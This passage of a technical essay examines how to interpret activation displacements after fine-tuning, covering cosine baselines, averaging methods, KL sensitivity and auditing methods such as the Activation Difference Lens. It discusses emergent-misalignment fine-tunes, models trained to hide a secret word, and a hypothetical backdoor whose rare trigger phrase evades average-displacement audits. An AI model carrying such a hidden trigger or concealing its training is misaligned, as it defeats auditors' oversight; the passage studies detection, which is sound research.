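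Chopra pushed the original activations along each direction and counted how many features switched on or off, to see which features the directions affect. WildJailbreak had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. Chopra concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the totals are just ten times the number of directions that cause unusually many flips, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22, because the method keeps the ten most often flipped features for each of them. The SAE cosines instead show much more change at layer 22 than at layer 7, even for WildJailbreak. This way of counting also makes the breakdown by feature category unreliable. For example, code-related features make up 40 percent of those flipped at layer 22 after MultiNLI training, but that is only four features out of ten.

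### What counts as a high displacement cosine

In two dimensions, two random directions often have a cosine of 0.5 or more. In thousands of dimensions they almost never do. To see why, rotate the axes so that one of the two vectors points along the first axis. If the other has length 1, the cosine is simply its first coordinate. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of

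1 / √d

That is 0.016 for Llama-3-8B (width d = 4,096), 0.025 for GPT2-XL (d = 1,600) and 0.029 for Gemma 3 1B.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this scale to judge cosines between steering vectors in models with 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates. It treats any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero, though with 2,560 coordinates 0.05 is only about 2.5 standard deviations. The cutoff doesn't affect the main result, because three of the four vectors for Gemma-3 12B had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other.

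However, a cosine well above the level expected for random directions is only weak evidence that two displacements are related. Activations and their displacements are not spread evenly over all directions, so even unrelated ones tend to have much higher cosines than random directions do. A shared mean is one reason. Suppose two unrelated fine-tunes both add the same vector of length 3, perhaps because both use the same chat format, and each also adds its own vector of length 4. If all these vectors are at right angles, the two displacements have length 5 and a cosine of 9/25 = 0.36. With 4,096 coordinates, that is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean of zero for random directions, although the subjects of the two fine-tunes have nothing in common.

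A few dominant coordinates have a similar effect. If a single coordinate holds half the squared length of both displacements, with the same sign, the cosine will be about 0.5 even if the other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated. If the sign varies, the cosine will be about 0.5 or −0.5. More generally, if λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction and the mean is zero, the spread of cosines is roughly

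1 / √d_eff, where d_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

When all the λ_i are equal, d_eff is d. When ten directions share all the variance equally, d_eff is 10 and the spread is 0.32, regardless of the model's width.

Subtracting each change's mean displacement, or leaving out the largest coordinates, shows how much of a cosine comes from these sources. But it can also remove the effect being studied, since the effect of fine-tuning may itself be a shift common to all prompts.

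The most useful baseline comes from fine-tuning the same reference model on several unrelated subjects, measuring the displacements on the same prompts at the same layer, and calculating the cosine for every pair. A cosine of 0.40 between an edit and a fine-tune is no evidence of a special relationship if the baseline cosines run from 0.30 to 0.45, but strong evidence if they run from −0.05 to 0.05. The text format and training settings should match, as in the earlier control for training content.

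Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, show why the choice of baseline matters. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on insecure code or risky financial advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They then tested whether the same fine-tuning moved activations on test prompts in the same directions as on training prompts. To do this, they computed the principal directions of the training displacements and reconstructed each test displacement from the training mean and the first k of these directions.

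With 128 directions, at the last token of the prompt, the cosine between the rebuilt and the true displacement was about 0.7 to 0.9. These models have 5,120 coordinates, so 128 random directions would give only about √(128/5,120) = 0.16. The displacements clearly do overlap. (The cosine also rose steadily with k, but that is largely by construction, since more directions can reproduce more of any vector.)

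Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a test prompt's displacement is easier to rebuild when its activation already overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. At layer 32, overlap with 128 training directions explained 84 percent of the variation, compared with 3 percent for random directions. At layer 64, the last layer, the figures were 26 and 4 percent. The comparison with random directions is a good control for the effect of overlap, but it doesn't show how similar the displacements would be after harmless fine-tuning. If training on sound financial advice also gave cosines of 0.7 to 0.9, the similarity would have little to do with bad behaviour.

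### Two ways of averaging

With many prompts, one can compute a displacement cosine for each and average the results, or average each change's displacements first and compute a single cosine between the means. The two methods can even disagree about the sign:

| | Edit | Fine-tune | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 |
| Prompt 2 | (1, −3) | (1, 3) | −0.8 |
| Mean displacement | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

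On each prompt, the edit and the fine-tune move the activation in largely opposite directions, so the mean of the cosines is −0.8. But averaging the displacements over prompts cancels the opposing parts and leaves the same mean displacement for both changes.

The mean of the cosines measures whether two changes agree on individual prompts, while the cosine of the means measures whether their average displacements across prompts agree. The cosine of the means gives more weight to prompts with long displacements. Suppose the edit and the fine-tune move the activation by (10, 0) and (1, 0) respectively on the first prompt, and by (0, 1) and (0, 10) on the second. The cosine is 1 on each prompt, so the mean of the cosines is 1. The mean displacements are (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5), and their cosine is 0.20.

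The cosine of the means also compares displacements from different prompts, because the dot product of two means is the average dot product over every pairing of an edit displacement with a fine-tuning displacement. With 80 prompts, 6,320 of the 6,400 pairings combine different prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes a related observation about steering vectors, which are averages of the differences between paired activations. Pairing the same activations differently leaves the average unchanged but changes how well the individual differences align with it.

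A simple control is to shuffle the prompts for one of the two changes, pairing the edit's displacement on one prompt with the fine-tune's displacement on another, and then recompute the mean of the cosines. In the table, shuffling raises this mean from −0.8 to 1. If shuffling makes no difference in real data, any agreement comes from a shift common to all prompts.

Which average is better depends on the question. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares very different steering methods by reducing each to the mean shift it causes over a set of prompts. This makes the methods comparable, but it discards any part of a method's effect that changes direction from prompt to prompt. Means are also noisy when there are few prompts. In the earlier example with 80 displacements of length 5, the measured mean had length 1 and the corrected length was 0.83. The means of two independent samples like this,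 drawn from the same change, would have a cosine of only about 0.7. Comparing the means from two halves of the prompts for a single change shows how high a cosine one can expect.

The order of averaging also matters for the raw cosine. Unlike Chopra, Nadipalli averaged all of a dataset's activations before computing one cosine per layer. Averaging first cancels opposite displacements on different inputs, as in Billa's averages, so the fall in cosine in BERT's last layers must come from a shift shared by the inputs.

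### Short displacements

The cosine formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, so the displacement cosine is undefined when either displacement is zero. This happens in every layer below an edit. Common software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero and returns 0, which looks the same as two displacements at right angles. It is better to leave those layers blank on a plot.

Very short displacements give a number, but it may be mostly noise. Suppose two changes push the activation in exactly the same direction by a length s, and each measurement has its own random error of length e. The expected cosine is about

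s² / (s² + e²)

This cosine is 0.96 when the error is a fifth as long as the displacement, 0.5 when the two are equally long, and 0.1 when the error is three times as long. A cosine near zero can therefore mean either that two changes are unrelated or that they are too small to measure.

Noise can also raise the cosine. Both displacements normally subtract the same recording of the reference model, so any error in that recording enters both. If neither change has any effect and all three recordings have independent errors of length e, the dot product of the displacements is about e² and both squared lengths are about 2e², so the cosine is about 0.5. Running the reference model separately for each displacement, at a different batch size, removes most of this false agreement.

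An average of cosines makes matters worse by counting a displacement of length 0.01 as much as one of length 10. ROME is an extreme case. At the edited layer, all its displacements lie along one line, so the cosine between the displacements on any two prompts is 1 or −1, even if the edit has practically no effect on one of them. One can exclude displacements shorter than, say, five times the noise and report how many prompts that removes. Another option is to pool the prompts before dividing:

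Σ δ_A · δ_B / √(Σ ‖δ_A‖² · Σ ‖δ_B‖²)

where each sum runs over prompts. This keeps the prompts matched but gives short displacements little weight.

### Is the ordinary angle the right one?

A more basic objection is that the angle between two vectors depends on the units of each coordinate. The displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Dividing it by 3 instead gives a cosine of −0.8. If a model would work equally well in any of these units, none of the three cosines is more correct than the others.

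Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that this problem arises at the output. The logit of a token y is the dot product λ · γ(y), where λ is the final activation after normalisation and γ(y) is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Stretching λ along any axis and shrinking every γ(y) along that axis by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it doesn't determine which lengths and angles are right.

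They propose choosing the geometry by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary either without the other, as with language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A *causal inner product* is a replacement for the dot product that puts the directions of such concepts at right angles. Assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, Park and colleagues derive a family of these products and, having no principle for choosing among them, use the simplest:

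⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over all tokens. This version applies to differences between unembedding vectors. Displacements are differences between activations, and for those the same theory gives the matrix without the inverse:

⟨δ_A, δ_B⟩ = δ_Aᵀ Cov(γ) δ_B

A displacement δ of the final activation changes the logit of token y by δ · γ(y). The causal cosine between two displacements is therefore the ordinary correlation, over the whole vocabulary, between the logit changes they produce. Stretching an axis doesn't affect the causal cosine, because the logits stay the same.

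The causal cosine can differ greatly from the Euclidean cosine. Suppose the unembedding vectors vary along the first axis but all have the same second coordinate. The displacements (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a Euclidean cosine of −0.92. But moving along the second axis shifts all logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The two displacements therefore have the same effect on the probabilities, and their causal cosine is 1. One drawback of the causal cosine is that it counts every token equally, including thousands that would never occur in the context.

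The evidence that the causal inner product captures meaning is mixed. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and found that most separable pairs were nearly at right angles. The Euclidean product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, but it failed in Gemma-2B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that multiplying by the inverse covariance makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. It found this for words for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, for categories of random words, and even with an untrained unembedding matrix. Near-perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence that the geometry is right. This criticism doesn't affect the link between the causal cosine and logit changes, which follows from algebra.

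The argument about units also applies less to the residual stream than to the output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that which coordinate changes preserve a model's function depends on where its activations are read. Inside an attention head, one can apply any invertible linear map to the queries and undo it in the keys, so angles between queries carry no information about the function the model computes. This operation does not change the residual stream.

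Normalisation further limits how the residual stream's coordinates can change without changing the model's output. Stretching one axis would change the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, and later weights can't generally undo that. Rotations are still possible, but they don't change cosines. The learned scale is applied after normalisation, and the next matrix can compensate for any change in it, so a displacement cosine is better defined before the learned scale than after it.

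Even a well-defined angle may not be the one that matters to later layers. The causal inner product doesn't solve this problem for intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues say they don't cover. *FishBack* (2026) tested an output-based geometry at these layers, using it to choose steering directions that should have few side effects. Applied unchanged at early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it gave nearly the same directions as Euclidean geometry (median cosine about 0.95) and didn't reduce the side effects.

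It worked better after a correction with the Jacobian, the matrix J that gives the change in the final activation for a small change at the earlier layer. For displacements, this means comparing Jδ_A with Jδ_B instead of δ_A with δ_B. J differs from prompt to prompt and is accurate only for small changes, so it may be unreliable for a displacement as large as the 28 percent one in Gemma. In that case, one can add each displacement to the reference model's activation, run the remaining layers, and correlate the resulting logit changes.

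## Whether a larger displacement means a larger change in behaviour

It is tempting to treat the size of a displacement as a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The argument has three steps:

1. A model computes its output from its hidden activations.
2. The further the activations move, the more the output changes.
3. The length of the displacement therefore measures the change in behaviour.

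A larger displacement doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour, because the output can depend strongly on some directions of the activation and hardly at all on others. But if the displacement after some layer is zero at every token, and both models have the same weights from there on, their outputs are identical.

### How sensitive the output is to each direction

For a small displacement δ, the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token probabilities to the changed model's is approximately

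KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ

where G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction of the activation. There is no term proportional to δ itself because, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains, the divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, so its slope there is zero. Doubling a small displacement therefore quadruples the divergence.

*FishBack* derives G as JᵀHJ. The Jacobian J maps the displacement to the final activation, and H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by the probability the model currently gives it. The displacement changes each token's logit, and the formula takes half the variance of those changes, with the same weights.

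Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two tokens, and a displacement raises the first one's logit by 0.2. The variance is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.2² = 0.01, so the divergence is about 0.005. If the first token instead starts with probability 0.99, the variance is 0.99 · 0.01 · 0.2² and the divergence is about 0.0002, 25 times smaller. The same change in logits therefore changes the output distribution much less on a prompt where one token already has most of the probability.

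The differences between directions can be much larger than this. Take an activation with two coordinates and

G = diag(100, 0.01)

which means that the output is 10,000 times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second. A displacement of 0.1 along the first axis gives ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A displacement of 5 along the second axis gives ½ · 0.01 · 5² = 0.125 nats. The second displacement is 50 times as long but changes the output a quarter as much.

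The length of a displacement sets an upper limit on the change in behaviour. With this G, a displacement of length 0.1 can't cause a divergence above 0.5 nats, whatever its direction. But the lower limit for the same length is 0.00005 nats, so two displacements of that length can cause divergences that differ by up to a factor of 10,000.

Real models are also more sensitive in some directions than in others. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, standardised the coordinates and then ranked directions at the output by sensitivity. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, sensitivity fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank between the 2nd and the 80th direction, so the 80th would be about a fortieth as sensitive as the 2nd.

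The difference is large enough to affect experiments. *FishBack* compared two methods of choosing a steering direction that changes a verb's form, for instance from "run" to "runs". One method minimised the displacement's size under G, and the other weighted all directions equally. For the same change in the verb, the second method disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. These factors are modest compared with the toy example, probably because both directions aimed at the same target and so had much in common.

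### When the formula applies

Picozzi also tested the formula directly by adding small perturbations to the activations of 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.000. The prediction had no fitted constants, so this strongly supports the formula for small perturbations.

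The formula is accurate only for small displacements because it leaves out terms that grow with the cube and higher powers of the displacement. In the two-token example, raising one logit by 2.2 changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives a divergence of 0.60 nats, while the true value is 0.51. Errors can be much larger when the displacement also changes how later layers respond.

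The displacement also has to include every token position that the prediction depends on, not only the last one. Suppose two tokens have one coordinate each and the output depends only on the sum of the coordinates. For a suitable scale, G is then a 2 by 2 matrix of ones. Moving either token alone by 1 gives a divergence of 0.5, moving both by 1 gives 2, and moving one by 1 and the other by −1 gives 0. Adding the tokens' separate effects would give 1 in both of the last two cases.

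Finally, the layers above the measurement must be the same in both models, because G describes the reference model's layers. This is true from layer 8 onwards after a MEMIT edit to layers 3 to 8, but not at any intermediate layer after full fine-tuning. A fine-tune that changed only the last layer would cause no displacement below it but could still change every answer. Conversely, later layers can learn to cancel an earlier displacement, as in the rotated transformer whose output stayed the same.

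Anyone with access to both models can compute the KL divergence from their outputs without relying on these conditions. The formula still helps explain why the displacement's length is a poor substitute for the KL divergence.

### A direct test on forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared activation change with other predictors of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They had found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) at the same accuracy on the new task, and wanted a single quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods.

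The test required thousands of training runs, so they used a small image classifier, a three-layer perceptron with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. The digit task was to name any digit of the right parity, so any even digit counted as correct for an image of a 4. They then fine-tuned the classifier on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

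Five fine-tuning methods, each with 15 learning rates and several other settings, gave about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved during training. For each candidate predictor, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first (forward) | 0.96 |
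| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 change in weights | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| L2 change in activations | 0.55 |
| L1 change in activations | 0.52 |
| L1 change in weights | 0.34 |

Activation change accounts for about half of the variation, so it's informative, but much less so than KL divergence. The L2 distance between output distributions (the ordinary length of their difference) does no better than activation change, even though it measures the output directly. The advantage of KL divergence therefore can't come only from measuring outputs instead of activations.

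The researchers rejected activation change as a predictor of forgetting because the same shift in activations went with different amounts of forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. This difference can lower R² even if the relation within each method is tight. Suppose forgetting equals the activation change under one method and three times the activation change under the other. The relation is then perfect within each method, but a shift of 2 can mean a loss of either 2 or 6 points, so no single curve fits both.

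This is good evidence against using activation length to compare different training methods, at least in a small network, but it doesn't include a corresponding figure for a transformer. The table also lacks the most relevant alternative, an activation change weighted by the output's sensitivity. The Fisher-weighted measure applies that kind of weighting to the parameters, using inputs from the old task, and it reached only 0.58.

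Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for forward KL in language models, compared with 0.96 in a small image classifier. The language models were Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested on six unrelated benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (September 2026) gives the 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the image classifier.

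Their language model results also give some support to internal measures. They compared fine-tuned models with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs using CKNNA, a version of CKA that considers only inputs that are close neighbours in both models. At similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also caused more forgetting, as expected, but two training methods are too few to establish how well CKNNA predicts forgetting.

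### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Later results for KL divergence in language models are less impressive. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, which first appeared in October 2025, found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. This is a Pearson correlation, which has to be squared before comparing it with an R². A straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation. (The match with the 0.52 for activations in the table above is a coincidence.)

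The paper's table lists 18 runs on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and recomputing the correlation from them also gives 0.52. Six of the runs used reinforcement learning, and all six had little forgetting. The correlation across the other 12 is only 0.37, which is weak enough to arise by chance. Much of the relation therefore comes from the difference between the reinforcement learning runs and the others.

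In some individual comparisons, the run with the higher KL lost fewer points. Training the Llama model on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions gave a KL of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points, while training it on a larger model's answers gave a higher KL, 48.4, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points. In the Qwen model, one supervised run lost 14.0 points with a KL of only 3.0, while a reinforcement-learning run on an arithmetic task lost 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9. The arithmetic runs have by far the largest KL values in the table, up to 1,254.7, so the estimates probably add up KL over whole responses. If so, tasks with longer responses get higher values, which makes the pooled correlation harder to interpret.

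*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging KL per token. It tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B after training on new facts. On one dataset, higher KL correlated with more forgetting of both instruction following and mathematics. On a biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Neither result is firm, because each correlation used only six runs and would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 percent level.

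*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for an explanation of forgetting inside the model by measuring how much fine-tuning degrades the attention heads in an existing circuit, a group of components that together carry out a task. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, supervised fine-tuning disrupted circuits more and caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that internal measurements can add information that KL divergence lacks, although damage to particular circuits is a much more specific measurement than the length of a displacement.

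The KL results test whether KL measured on the new task predicts forgetting on other tasks, which is a demanding test. KL on a given prompt still measures exactly how far the next-token probabilities on that prompt have moved, while the length of the activation displacement does not. That length also has no better record of predicting what happens on other prompts.

### Equal lengths with different effects

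Researchers have also changed activations directly and compared changes of the same length, which removes any difference in training. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations at an early layer with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. As a control, he replaced them with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the reconstructions caused a larger KL divergence than the random vectors.

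The result depended on the choice of random vectors. With the more realistic baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2 Small's activations at the input to layer 6 along chosen directions, by lengths from 0 to 101, and averaged the KL divergence over two million tokens. Two real activations at that point are 82 apart on average.

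The sensitivity formula shows how a random vector can be an unusually mild comparison. Suppose that GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, has a sensitivity of 100 in ten directions and 0.01 in the other 758. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly, so its average sensitivity is (10 · 100 + 758 · 0.01)/768, or about 1.3. An error with half its squared length in the ten sensitive directions has an average sensitivity of 50, so it causes about 38 times the divergence of a random vector of the same length. Gurnee's original finding about SAEs therefore needed revising, but in both studies the effect of a given length depended on the direction.

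A random vector as long as the fine-tuning displacement δ is a useful control for length, but it will probably change the output less than typical differences between real activations do. If δ changes the output more than the random vector does, that alone doesn't show that δ points in an especially important direction.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* cites another 2024 result, Lindsey's finding that removing an SAE feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it. If the feature contributes a vector v to the activation, removing it displaces the activation by −v and doubling it displaces the activation by v, so the quadratic formula gives the same divergence for both. Lindsey measured performance rather than KL divergence, but the asymmetry suggests that these changes were too large for the formula to be accurate.

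Work on activation plateaus shows that the effect of a displacement can also depend very unevenly on its length. A plateau is a region in which moving the activation barely changes what the model computes from it. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from their values on one prompt to their values on another. The output stayed nearly constant within a region and changed abruptly at a boundary, and a path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

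Suppose an activation lies at a distance of 3 from a boundary. A displacement of 2.9 towards the boundary would do almost nothing, while one of 3.1 could produce a different answer. On another prompt, whose activation lies 10 from the nearest boundary, both displacements would have little effect. Averaging displacement lengths over the two prompts ignores the distance to the boundary, which matters for behaviour. The formula also fails here, because G describes only the flat region around the starting point, not a boundary further away.

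More recent work has confirmed plateaus. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shinkle and Heimersheim, which found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement. The 2026 experiments therefore perturb the stream early, by default at layer 2, and measure the response at the second-to-last layer. They rotate each activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its norm the same, so that differences in length can't explain why different directions produce different responses.

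Later layers can amplify some displacements and dampen others, so plateaus can exist even though displacement tends to grow with depth. If plateaus absorb most small early displacements, a displacement's length at an early layer is an especially poor guide to the change in output. Testing whether a particular displacement lies within a plateau requires adding it to the reference model's activations and running the remaining layers.

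### Changes that appear only on rare prompts

Even a perfect measure of behavioural change on each prompt can miss a change if the prompts don't trigger it. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to give dangerous advice whenever a prompt contains a certain unusual phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Activations move by 50 on prompts with the phrase and by 0.1 on all others. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the phrase, the average displacement over a very large random sample is 0.105, compared with 0.1 if the phrase had no effect, and numerical noise alone could hide that difference.

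A random sample of 80 prompts has a 0.8 percent chance of including at least one prompt with the phrase. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires about 30,000 prompts. Reporting the largest displacement along with the average helps only if the sample includes such a prompt.

Knowledge editing is designed to produce this pattern. A successful AlphaEdit edit, for example, causes little displacement on ordinary text but still changes the answer about its subject. Fine-tuning is often less selective, and the narrow fine-tunes discussed earlier shifted activations even on unrelated text. A small displacement on ordinary prompts therefore makes some kinds of change less likely, but it can't rule out a change that appears only rarely.

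KL divergence has the same weakness, since the outputs on ordinary prompts are also almost unchanged. Comparing weights partly avoids the problem, because it reveals a change even when no prompt in the sample triggers it, but it doesn't show what the change does. The best remedy is to include prompts on which the change is likely to be large, such as the training examples or questions about the edited facts. When these are unknown, one can search for prompts that produce large displacements, but failing to find any is weak evidence that none exist.

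### Where magnitude is useful

The length of a displacement is most useful for questions about the activations themselves, or for comparisons in which the direction stays nearly the same.

Displacement can show where a change first enters the network. Below the first changed layer, the displacement is zero apart from noise, so the first layer where it clearly exceeds the noise marks the beginning of the change. This need not be the layer with the largest displacement. Finding it requires running both models on identical text and checking every token. The method works for changes confined to a few layers, but full fine-tuning usually changes the embeddings and every layer, so there is no single starting point.

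Magnitude can also flag serious damage after many edits, when activations have left their normal range. Ren and colleagues compared performance during sequential editing with R, the displacement along each principal direction divided by the typical size of the activations there. They took the median over directions, averaged it over the edited layers, and computed rank correlations with four measures of performance:

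| Performance measure | MEMIT | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.20 |
| Paraphrases | −0.42 | −0.86 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated facts | −0.73 | −0.91 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning from the edit | −0.81 | −0.86 | 0.35 |

For ROME, larger distortion went with worse performance on all four measures. The same was true of MEMIT on every measure except paraphrases, where the correlation wasn't significant. None of AlphaEdit's correlations were significant. The p-values imply that each correlation is based on only nine points in the editing sequence. Both distortion and damage tend to increase with the number of edits, which could produce a strong correlation even if the distortion didn't cause the damage. Ren and colleagues note that a large R doesn't directly imply a failure in behaviour. It's a reason to test the model's abilities. The threshold for concern has to be set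 separately for each editing method.

The third use is ranking checkpoints from a single training run. If the displacement gets longer without changing direction, ½ δᵀGδ grows with the square of its length, so a longer displacement means a larger change in the output, as long as the displacement remains small. *RL's Razor* reports different curves for different training objectives, which is another reason to compare checkpoints only within a run.

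The ranking can fail when the direction changes during training. With G = diag(100, 0.01), suppose the displacement is (0.1, 1) at an early checkpoint and (0.05, 5) at a later one. Its length grows from about 1 to 5, but the divergence falls from 0.505 to 0.25 nats because the small component in the sensitive direction has halved. The displacement cosine between checkpoints measures how much the direction has changed, but it can stay high despite a small change in a very sensitive direction, so it's worth also measuring KL divergence at a few checkpoints.

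## Whether the direction of displacement shows what changed

The length of a displacement is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, but its direction may show what kind of change took place. If fine-tuning on cake recipes moves activations in a direction that represents baking, an auditor could work out the subject of the training without seeing the data. But a displacement vector is a list of thousands of numbers that mean little individually, so researchers first have to interpret it.

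### How a direction gets a meaning

One way to identify what changed is to project the displacement δ onto a direction whose meaning is already known. A direction for flattery, for example, can be computed like a steering vector, by subtracting activations for neutral answers from activations for flattering ones. If v is this direction scaled to length 1, then δ · v measures how far the activation has moved along it. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a displacement of (3, 4) moves the activation 5 units towards flattery, while the equally long displacement (4, −3) moves it 0 units.

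Directions that represent character traits are called persona vectors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites work from 2025 that used a model's representations of personas to control its traits during fine-tuning. A projection can only test for traits that someone thought of in advance, and what it measures depends on the examples used to compute the direction. If the flattering answers were also longer than the neutral ones, v partly measures length.

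Decoding a displacement into tokens requires no list of traits. The *logit lens* treats the displacement as a final activation and lists the tokens that would get the highest logits. Normalisation discards the vector's length, so even a displacement that is only rounding noise gives a list of top tokens. The logit lens also skips the layers between the measurement and the output.

*Patchscope* uses those layers. It gives the model a prompt with a repeating pattern, such as "cat → cat, tree → tree, ?", and inserts a multiple of the displacement at the last token. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming what the inserted vector represents.

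One can also steer with the displacement and read the text that the model writes.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens, the method introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, combines the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. It applies them to the mean displacement at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, measured at the middle layer. The researchers tested it on 33 models with known fine-tunes, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the false-fact models themselves and took the others from earlier studies:

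- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake.
- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports. This also made them behave badly on unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment.
- Six had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it.
- One had acquired a love of cats from training on sequences of numbers.

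Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of fine-tune. For the model with a preference for cats, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though its training data contained only numbers. Steering also revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice with its mean displacement and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

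To check that they weren't reading too much into such examples, the researchers asked an agent based on GPT-5 to describe the fine-tuning from the results. The agent saw the decoded tokens, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. In one version, it could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Another language model, which knew the true objective, graded the description from 1 to 5. The comparison agents saw only ordinary answers to the 20 prompts and otherwise had to rely on chatting with the models.

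| Agent | Broad objective (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement results and 5 chat prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Displacement results, no chat | 82% | 24% |
| 50 chat prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The gap in the middle column is convincing, and it didn't depend noticeably on which language models served as agent and grader. But a grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the agent only has to say that the training was about baking cakes. The paper also claims that the method is over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but this comparison probably depends on only one or two successes by the chat-only agent. One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so the figure probably counts individual runs, and there were five per model.

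The researchers steered the fine-tuned model, which already has the behaviour, so steering it with its own displacement exaggerates something it has learned. This helps identify what the training was about, but it doesn't show that the same vector would transfer the behaviour to the reference model.

In another test, the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, instead of those of the chat model from which each fine-tune started. The displacement therefore contained the effects of both chat training and the narrow fine-tune. For ten models with false facts, the agent's grades didn't change significantly, so the mean displacement mostly reflected the narrow fine-tune, although chat training had changed the model's behaviour far more broadly. An auditor who decodes a displacement and finds that it relates to cakes can't conclude that nothing else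 has changed.

### Replacing the activation along one direction

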